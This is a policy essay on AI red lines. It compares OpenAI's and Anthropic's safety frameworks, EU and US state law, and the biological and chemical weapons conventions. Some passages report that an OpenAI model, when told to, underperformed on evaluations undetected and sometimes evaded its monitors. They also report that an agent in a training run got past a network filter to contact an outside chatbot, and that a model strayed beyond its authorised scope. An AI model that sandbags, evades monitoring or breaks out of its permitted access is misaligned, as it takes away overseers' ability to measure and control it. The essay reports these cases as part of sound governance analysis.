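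Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* originally worked in much the same way, matching levels of capability to sets of protections called "AI Safety Levels". In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third set, which includes software that blocks requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. It left the fourth and later levels largely undefined, because it was hard to say what much more capable models would require.

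AI Lab Watch's blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI never says how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI also reserves the right to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without similar protection. It may do so only if it announces the change, finds that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are met.

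### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It introduced stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and monitoring of all agentic use of Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls and let the rest continue.

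OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a broader slowdown. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new controls included monitoring, which OpenAI estimated used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their outputs.

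OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

The evidence for the designation was strong. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While taking that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials with experts, it built an attack that broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. One browser and one operating system may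 not count as "many" systems, so OpenAI seems to have made the designation as a precaution.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its rule on halting development. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, says the company has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out. By that practice, the duty to halt began on 7 August. Yet some work on Astra continued, and OpenAI carried on with smaller-scale training after the two-week pause. The September announcement also links the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face, so the threshold was not the only reason for the pause.

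OpenAI could reply that the rule requires a halt only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and that it had specified them for the work it allowed. But the 2025 framework lists required security practices only for the High level. OpenAI said there that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, though it did not promise to. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI mentioned no new version when it designated and released Astra. It ended up judging Astra against a Critical standard that its framework did not contain. The fairest conclusion is probably that OpenAI slowed and restricted development but did not halt it.

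OpenAI also restricted Astra's release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber capabilities, with a programme for defenders to follow. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on other filters and monitors to stop the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

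OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses a weakness in those monitors. They partly depend on reading the model's written reasoning, and Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told Astra to deliberately do badly on evaluations, it did so undetected. It could also sometimes evade the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI had to instruct the model to do these things, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. But the Beijing line on deception concerns ability, so an inspector applying it would want to know much more about this result.

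OpenAI's later decisions were stricter. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI made both decisions in response to a model's behaviour, although its framework mainly sets limits on capabilities.

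### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to temporarily stop training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. A later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, allowed the company to use interim measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately.

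Anthropic removed the general pledge on 24 February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July still requires the company to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Roughly, these are models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or whose work on AI research has helped double the pace of progress.

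| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
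| A competitor is close and has weak protections | No duty to delay, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The third row describes an ordinary race, where a red line would matter most. Anthropic's main argument is that stopping alone in that situation could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

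Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time a longer laboratory study ended. Anthropic also said that politicians had moved towards competition and growth, which made regulation less likely, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest protections. It cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

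The argument about competition has some force. In the deterrence condition, a rival's progress raises *G*, the gain from ignoring the limit, and a voluntary policy does little to offset that gain. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and a company that wants to keep selling its models benefits from making it. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not sufficiently reduce. Press accounts of that promise mention no exception for a race. Anthropic could perhaps still comply by raising the level of risk it calls intolerable, in which case the promise would restrict it very little.

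*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections. The company also promised regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases. At the end of August 2026, it disclosed that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks that month, although its policy no longer contained a general pledge to do so.

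Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy did more damage to trust. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defense of the new version written in a personal capacity, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. A commenter on LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. They can both be right. A promise that its maker may rewrite still shows what the maker currently intends, but others should not rely on it when it becomes harder to keep.

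### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

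An external auditor would improve on the frameworks, which leave the final decision to the chief executive. But internal controls, an auditor and a committee only check compliance with a limit; they are not limits themselves. If the auditor uses each company's own framework, Anthropic could pass while staying in a race that the old version of its policy might have required it to leave. An auditor who found a breach could embarrass the company, but the accord gives no court or regulator the power to punish it.

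### How the EU words a ban

Article 5 of the EU AI Act is much closer to a real red line. Since February 2025 it has prohibited a short list of practices, including manipulation that causes significant harm, predicting crime solely from a person's profile, and inferring emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. In 2026 the EU added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December, according to The National Law Review.

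The ban on social scoring shows how much drafting a prohibition needs. It forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use an AI system that rates people over time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to either of two results:

- bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from;
- bad treatment that is unjustified, or out of proportion to the behaviour.

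A bank may use repayment records to decide on a loan because the data and the decision concern the same thing. A city that refused people housing because an AI system had scored their jaywalking would probably be in breach. Judges will still disagree about what is "disproportionate", as they do about terms in many areas of law, but their rulings gradually make the word clearer. No one is responsible for interpreting "unduly" in the Beijing red line on power seeking.

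National authorities enforce the ban and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. Even a one in four chance of that fine would mean an expected cost of €175 million, which is probably more than most companies could earn from social scoring.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers almost none of the risks on the Beijing list. It does not ban self-replication, cyberattacks or help with weapons of mass destruction. It mostly forbids uses that few large AI companies depend on, which presumably made it easier to adopt. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

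### Brussels and the most capable models

The Act addresses those dangers by placing duties on the developers of general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then test the model, protect it against theft, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents.

These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Astra reached the Critical level within weeks of the Commission getting these powers, so the Commission could in principle have kept the model off the EU market.

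Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with EU law. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, under criteria they set out in their own frameworks. This gives company thresholds some indirect legal weight, because a signatory that ignored its own criteria would struggle to persuade the Commission that it had properly reduced the risk. But the legal duty is to reduce the risk, so the Commission could find that a company had complied with its threshold and still broken the law.

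### When a state makes companies follow their own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to comply with it, so a company's own threshold can become legally binding. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The companies have written separate documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) explained that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law, while its Frontier Governance Framework covers its legal obligations. The "Tier 3" cyber definition in the Frontier Governance Framework is almost identical to the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework. But the Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower bar for harm. It covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness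 Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In its legal compliance document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable, but only its Preparedness Framework contains an explicit instruction to halt development at the Critical level. A California prosecutor who thought OpenAI should have stopped work on Astra in August would therefore have trouble pointing to a legal duty to do so. Anthropic also handles its legal obligations in a separate compliance framework, so dropping its pledge to pause did not necessarily change what California could enforce.

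A company can also change the safety framework the law requires, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is small enough that a developer certain to be fined $1 million would still profit from a violation that brought in $2 million, and frontier models earn far more than that.

The RAISE Act, as New York legislators passed it in June 2025, would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths or serious injuries. The ban would have been a legal red line that no company could rewrite. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 drops the ban and broadly follows California's approach. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

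Since August 2025, Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act has prohibited anyone from using AI to provide therapy, though licensed therapists can use it for administrative work. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law doesn't concern company thresholds or catastrophic risk, but it covers all five questions in a few pages. This is easier when the prohibited act is narrow and a licensing authority already oversees the people most likely to commit it.

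| | Company frameworks | Article 5 of the EU AI Act | EU rules on general-purpose models | California's act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The company, until it changes the text | Anyone who supplies or uses a banned system in the EU | Developers that put models on the EU market | Large frontier developers |
| What exactly does it ban? | Release, or sometimes development, without adequate safeguards | Listed uses, such as social scoring | Failing to assess and reduce systemic risk | Breaking one's own published legal framework |
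| How would anyone see a breach? | The company's own tests and reports, with some outside review | Complaints and investigations | Documents, incident reports and the Commission's own tests | Published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers |
| Who decides that there was one? | Company executives, subject to the board | National authorities, then courts | The Commission, then the EU's Court of Justice | A court, if the attorney general sues |
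| What follows? | Delay, restricted access or a revised policy | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | Restriction, recall, or a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Up to $1 million per violation |

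## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban on purposes without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to hold disease agents without a peaceful purpose. It has no thresholds, unlike most AI laws and company frameworks, which use thresholds such as an amount of training compute or a number of deaths. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, according to UNODA. It is one of the two treaties the Beijing scientists cited when they wrote that no AI system should "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention".

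### A ban without a list

Article I covers biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. Under this rule, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, whether the treaty bans any agent depends on why someone holds it. A laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax to test a vaccine, but its government would be in breach if the laboratory grew anthrax by the tonne and had no vaccine programme.

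The wording goes back to a 1969 British draft. A list of forbidden microbes, though simpler, would have restricted vaccine researchers, who need many of the same organisms as weapon makers. It would also have encouraged states to develop agents that weren't listed, and the parties would have had to amend it whenever biologists found or made new ones.

The criterion has therefore remained useful as technology has changed. Article I applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers an AI-designed virus, without amendment, once someone makes it for a hostile purpose. In August 2026 the chair of a working group on the treaty drew delegates' attention to reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

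The drawback of banning purposes is that the same room, staff and equipment may be lawful or unlawful depending on what the government intends. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how well it worked. American officials considered the work defensive. But the treaty's exception for protective purposes appears in the paragraph on agents. A separate paragraph, which has no such exception, bans weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use. Critics thought the bomblet broke the treaty whatever the reason for building it.

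Article I also does not mention research. A state may study a dangerous microbe, but the treaty does not define when study becomes development. AI systems often help at the research stage, when someone is still designing an experiment.

The general-purpose criterion would be harder to apply to AI than to microbes. A large stock of a microbe is evidence of a weapons purpose, because no vaccine maker needs tonnes of anthrax. One copy of an AI model can help both a vaccine developer and a poisoner, so an inspector could not infer the purpose from the number of copies. A ban on models with no peaceful justification would also ban almost nothing, since nearly every capable model has one.

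### Helping others, national laws and complaints

Article III forbids a party to transfer biological weapons, or the agents and equipment the treaty bans, to any recipient. It also forbids a party to "assist, encourage, or induce" others to make or acquire them, but names only states, groups of states and international organisations. Read literally, the ban on assistance does not cover advice to a terrorist group. The parties have since declared that Article III covers recipients below the state level. That declaration carries weight in interpreting the treaty, but it applies more clearly to transfers than to advice.

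Article IV requires each party to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the forbidden activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. This duty extends the ban to individuals and companies through national law.

A party that believes another is violating the treaty can complain to the Security Council under Article VI. The complaint should include all possible evidence, though the treaty gives the party no means of collecting any. The Council may investigate, and the parties must cooperate, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

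Russia made the first complaint of this kind in October 2022, when it accused the United States of running a military biological programme with Ukraine and asked the Council to set up a commission of inquiry. Only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Western governments had called the accusation disinformation, and they may well have been right, but the vote did not establish that, as Russia and the United States each had a vote and a veto.

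### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, expanded its biological weapons programme after signing, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases. The general-purpose criterion made this cover story plausible, because a real vaccine enterprise would have needed much of the same equipment.

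Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the work had continued in violation of the treaty. Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom then agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits stopped in the mid-1990s after the three governments failed to agree on access to military laboratories.

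Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed President Nixon when he renounced biological weapons in 1969. Alibek changed his mind after he visited American sites in 1991. Inspections might therefore have helped the United States too, by letting it prove that it had stopped. Without them, Soviet officials could tell themselves that they were only matching an American program.

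In the deterrence condition, *p* was close to zero for the Soviet Union if the Security Council alone could confirm a breach, because the Soviet Union had a veto there.

### How scientists solved the Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military microbiology facility. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected that the facility had released spores into the air and raised the matter with Moscow in 1980. Both explanations had some scientific support. The Soviet one was plausible because livestock get anthrax and people can catch it by eating infected meat.

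The evidence came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes from autopsies, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) then used interviews and records to map where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died further along the same line, in villages up to about 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before people fell ill. Bad meat would not explain why the human and animal cases lay downwind of the facility.

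This settled the cause of the outbreak, but not whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. The researchers estimated that the release might have weighed less than a gram, and a laboratory could hold that much anthrax for vaccine research. The evidence of an illegal purpose came from defectors and Yeltsin's admission. Investigators of an AI incident could face a similar problem, because they might learn from system logs exactly what a model did but not why its developer had given it the ability.

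### The protocol that failed in 2001

Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s drafting a protocol that would have added inspections. States would have declared their most relevant laboratories, a new organisation would have visited some of them at random, and parties could have requested investigations of suspected breaches. By spring 2001 the chair had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages.

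On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said that redrafting could not fix it. He gave three main reasons:

- the visits would do little to catch cheats, because so much biological equipment has legitimate uses;
- inspectors might expose secrets of American biodefence programmes and drug companies;
- the protocol might weaken the export controls that some states use to keep materials from weapon makers.

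The first reason has some force. Inspectors on a random visit to a pharmaceutical plant could find machines capable of making weapons but no evidence of what they had made last month. But supporters of the protocol hoped that a state with a secret programme would have to lie consistently in its declarations and to visitors, and would risk being caught in a contradiction. They did not expect visits to prove innocence. Inspectors would also have asked about American biodefence work, so the United States had its own interest in the outcome.

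The negotiations stopped, and the parties did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022.

### The working group of 2022 to 2026

In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, possibly with some legally binding measures. It works by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommended another working group on compliance and verification. That group would consider compulsory declarations, inspections on and off site, rapid investigations of suspected breaches and perhaps a permanent organisation. The October draft would also have expanded the treaty's support unit from four staff to seven.

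The governments failed to agree on a final report in December 2025. They met again in February 2026 and for the ninth session, from 17 to 21 August. On its first day, several delegations refused to confirm wording they had accepted in informal talks. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, and India wanted any arrangement to treat all states equally. Iran and Russia had raised objections at earlier sessions.

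The mood improved later in the week. The Dutch diplomat leading the verification talks proposed describing their scope in the language of Article I. A UN transcript shows him presenting this as a way to avoid prescribing too much to the experts. Delegations accepted most of this section. CBW Events notes that by the end of the session they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the report. However, the agreement on each paragraph is provisional, and the unsettled text includes the role of consensus. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that controls on transfers remained deeply contested. Some states want easier access to biological technology, and others want to keep the right to refuse exports.

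Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The tenth session, scheduled for 7 to 11 December, is the last before the group's mandate expires. Even if that session succeeds, the proposed verification group would, under the draft, report to the review conference after next, which CBW Events expects in 2032. The chair suggested in August that governments might put some measures into effect earlier, at the 2027 conference.

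### Could AI do the verifying?

In September 2025, President Trump surprised diplomats by announcing at the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*).

American officials gave more detail at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their voluntary annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification separately but did not explain how AI would do it. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that the speakers avoided questions about how anyone would test such a system or maintain confidence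 in it. The United States had also not submitted a working paper on the subject.

Fluegel still sees a political opportunity, because the United States had resisted verification for so long. He thinks it could support the treaty by giving poorer states AI tools for biomedical research and reporting. This seems sensible, although the American question about "legally-binding" in August suggests the opportunity is limited.

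AI could plausibly help identify suspected violators. A program might notice that a supposed yoghurt factory had bought unusual filters and hired three specialists in airborne disease. But the owner could have an innocent explanation, and somebody would have to visit the factory to check it. A government accused by an American AI system would also want to know how the system reached its conclusion. Better software would not fix the treaty's lack of a right to inspect sites and an accepted judge of violations.

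### When AI helps someone make a biological weapon

Only a state, not an AI system, can violate the Biological Weapons Convention. The state's responsibility depends on who used the system and what the government did.

| What happened | Is a state in breach? |
|---|---|
| A government laboratory used AI to develop a weapon | Yes, under Article I |
| A government knowingly used AI to help another state's weapons programme | Yes, under Article III |
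| A company gave such help on its government's instructions | Yes, because the company's conduct counts as the state's |
| A criminal used a commercial model to make a weapon | Only if a state neglected its duty to prohibit and prevent this |

The third row follows the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), which attribute private conduct to a state that instructs, directs or controls it. Licensing or taxing an AI company would not be enough to attribute the company's conduct to the state.

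The fourth row is the most likely case and the hardest to judge. Article IV requires "necessary measures", but a single crime does not prove that a government failed to take them. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide requires states to do what they reasonably can, not to succeed every time. The Court was interpreting a different treaty, but a similar standard would make sense here. A government that had outlawed biological weapons and investigated credible threats would probably comply. A government that knew a model was giving criminals workable instructions, had the power to intervene and did nothing would find it much harder to show that it had complied.

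If the developer is in California and the weapon maker is in another country, that country clearly has to stop the production. The United States' duty under Article IV is less clear, because the article mentions making and holding weapons but not advice.

### What Resolution 1540 adds

The Security Council closed part of this gap in April 2004 with Resolution 1540. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every UN member, including those outside the Biological Weapons Convention. States must not give any support to non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws against such attempts and against acting as an accomplice to them, assisting them or financing them. They must also control related materials, including through border and export checks.

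The rule on assistance matters most for AI. A national law that meets the resolution should cover someone who uses a chatbot to help a terrorist design a pathogen, even if the pathogen is never made. The resolution's definition of "related materials" also includes technology that could be used for design, but only if a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national list covers it. A state could therefore bring AI models with dangerous biological abilities under this definition by adding them to its control list, though the resolution doesn't require it to.

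Resolution 1540 is also weakly enforced. A committee collects national reports and helps states find assistance, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties.

### Where a developer stands

Section 175 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to knowingly help a foreign state or an organisation do so. The maximum sentence is life in prison. It is a separate offence to knowingly hold agents of a type or quantity that a peaceful purpose cannot reasonably justify. With this offence, Congress put a version of the general-purpose criterion into criminal law.

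The word "knowingly" protects most AI developers. A company may know from its own tests that a model can help with weapons, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, without knowing that a particular customer intends to make a weapon. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorism, the US Supreme Court likewise refused to hold social media companies liable merely because terrorists had used services open to everyone. But if a company's monitors identified a customer who was building a weapon and the company kept helping, prosecutors could argue that it had the necessary knowledge.

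The weapons treaties already cover much deliberate assistance, while careless release falls mostly under other laws, such as the EU's duty to reduce systemic risk. The treaties don't prohibit a company from building or selling a model that substantially increases strangers' ability to design a weapon, but the Beijing line would.

States could narrow the gap without a new treaty. The parties could agree at the 2027 review conference that "necessary measures" under Article IV include testing and safeguards for AI models with dangerous biological abilities. The October 2025 draft refers to this only indirectly, by mentioning national measures against the misuse of biology through "emerging and converging technologies". Any such agreement would need consensus, and national legislatures would still have to define which abilities are dangerous.

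### What the ban has achieved

Biological weapons never became widespread despite the lack of inspectors, and CBW Events gives the treaty much of the credit. The treaty probably deserves some, but the weapons are also hard to control and can infect the army that uses them. The United States abandoned its own programme in 1969, before the treaty existed.

The treaty's clearest effect is on what governments will defend in public. Nuclear powers boast about their arsenals, but no government today admits to wanting biological weapons. Even the Soviet Union lied about its programme instead of withdrawing from the treaty. Secrecy makes a weapon less useful, since a state cannot parade it or use it to threaten an enemy. The treaty also gave governments a reason to criminalise private work on biological weapons, which matters more as the necessary skills spread.

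The convention has done much less to stop a powerful state that is willing to lie. The US State Department reported in 2024 that it believed Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes. Russia denies this, and other states have no agreed way to find out who is right.

An AI red line without inspectors could have a similar effect if it banned something most people found disgusting, such as using AI to make a plague. Breaking a ban on highly capable models would be less shameful, because companies advertise that capability and governments are proud of it.

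| | Biological Weapons Convention | Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | 189 states parties, and people and companies only through national law | All UN members |
| What exactly does it ban? | Developing, making or holding agents without a peaceful justification, and helping other states to do so | State support for non-state weapon makers; states must also outlaw private assistance |
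| How would anyone see a breach? | Intelligence, defectors, scientific detective work and voluntary reports | National police work and reports to a committee |
| Who decides that there was one? | The Security Council can investigate a complaint, subject to the veto; otherwise each state judges for itself | National courts for individuals, and the Security Council for states |
| What follows? | Whatever the Council or individual states choose | Criminal penalties for individuals, and possible Council action against a state |

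## The Chemical Weapons Convention: declarations, thresholds and inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention has most of the machinery that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. Its 193 states parties must declare certain chemicals and factories every year, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, sends inspectors to check them. The OPCW has about 500 staff, whereas the biological convention's support unit would have had seven under last year's draft. The chemical convention entered into force in April 1997. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed.

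### From purposes to lists

The ban is very broad. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Such a chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The same applies to precursors, the ingredients of toxic chemicals. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The definition of a chemical weapon also covers munitions and devices specifically designed to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals.

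The general-purpose criterion defines a chemical weapon by its intended purpose, which inspectors cannot see. Chlorine is lawful at a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon when a soldier loads it into a bomb, and nobody could inspect every waterworks in the world.

The Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments declare and where inspectors go. Article II specifies that the schedules exist for verification, so a chemical that is not on them, such as chlorine, is still illegal as a weapon.

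The schedules rank chemicals by their danger as weapons and their value to industry. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin and their closest precursors. NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals*, a copy of the schedules from India's national authority, lists "little or no use" for permitted purposes as one of the criteria for Schedule 1. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, although armies have used some of them as weapons. A fourth category covers factories that make unlisted organic chemicals, because their equipment could be switched to other products.

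A government must declare every site that exceeds the annual threshold for its category. Every declared Schedule 1 facility is open to routine inspection. The other categories have a separate, usually higher threshold for inspection. The rules for Schedule 2 are in the treaty's verification annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

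| Category | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Usually 100 grams | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms |
| Schedule 2, part A, all others | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

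A state may also hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals altogether.

The thresholds are a compromise between safety and cost. A site that makes nine tonnes of a part B chemical a year is exempt from routine inspections, although that amount might be very useful to an army. With lower thresholds, inspectors would visit more such sites, but also many small firms that pose no danger.

### An ink ingredient

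Suppose a company in northern England plans to start making a part B chemical that ink manufacturers buy. It expects to make 12 tonnes next year, which is above both thresholds.

The British government must declare the plan to the OPCW by early November, at least 60 days before the year begins. The declaration gives the site's address, the buildings involved, the plant's capacity, the expected amount, the months of production and the intended use. If a customer places an unexpected order in June, the government must declare the extra production at least five days before it starts.

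A second declaration, due within 90 days of the end of the year, covers what actually happened that year. The company reports to a national authority, which passes the information on. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) explain that the company must report how much it made, sold, exported and threw away. The treaty binds the United Kingdom, but the company's duty to report comes from domestic law. Under that law, it is a crime to fail to return the form without a reasonable excuse or to knowingly give false information.

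A company cannot avoid making a declaration by dividing production among several buildings. In the British guidance's example, three plants on one site make 50, 30 and 45 kilograms of a part A chemical. Each amount is below the 100-kilogram threshold, but the site's total is 125 kilograms, so the company must submit a record for all three plants.

The OPCW must carry out its first inspection of the ink ingredient site within a year of the first declaration of production. It chooses a date the company cannot predict, then gives the government at least 48 hours' notice. The visit can last up to 96 hours, or longer if both sides agree.

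The inspectors have three aims:

- to check that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals;
- to check that production matches the declarations;
- to check that nobody has diverted the chemical to a forbidden use.

Inspectors may look at storage areas, pipes, control equipment and waste treatment. They also read the company's records and take samples. If the company recorded making 12 tonnes, selling nine and storing two, they will ask about the missing tonne. It may have gone to waste treatment, and should then appear in the disposal log. An unexplained gap would give the OPCW a specific question to put to the British government, though it would not prove that anyone had made a weapon.

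The rules also protect trade secrets. The annex's list of areas that inspectors may examine includes the outside of the reaction vessels but not the inside, and governments can classify the information they hand over. The United States rejected the biological protocol in 2001 partly out of concern for company secrets, although American chemical companies already accept inspections under the chemical convention.

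After the first visit, the OPCW and the government normally sign an agreement on how later inspections will work. The inspectors also assess the site's risk, including how easily someone could convert the plant to make a weapon, which affects how often they return. They may make at most two routine visits a year. Cutting production to eight tonnes would not end the inspections immediately, because the thresholds apply to any of the previous three years as well as the coming one.

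A company can export Schedule 2 chemicals only to buyers in other states parties. This rule took effect in 2000 and gives countries a commercial reason to join the convention. The Beijing scientists' proposal to deny market access to countries with inadequate AI rules therefore has a working precedent, although chemicals are much easier to stop at a border than files.

### What routine inspections miss

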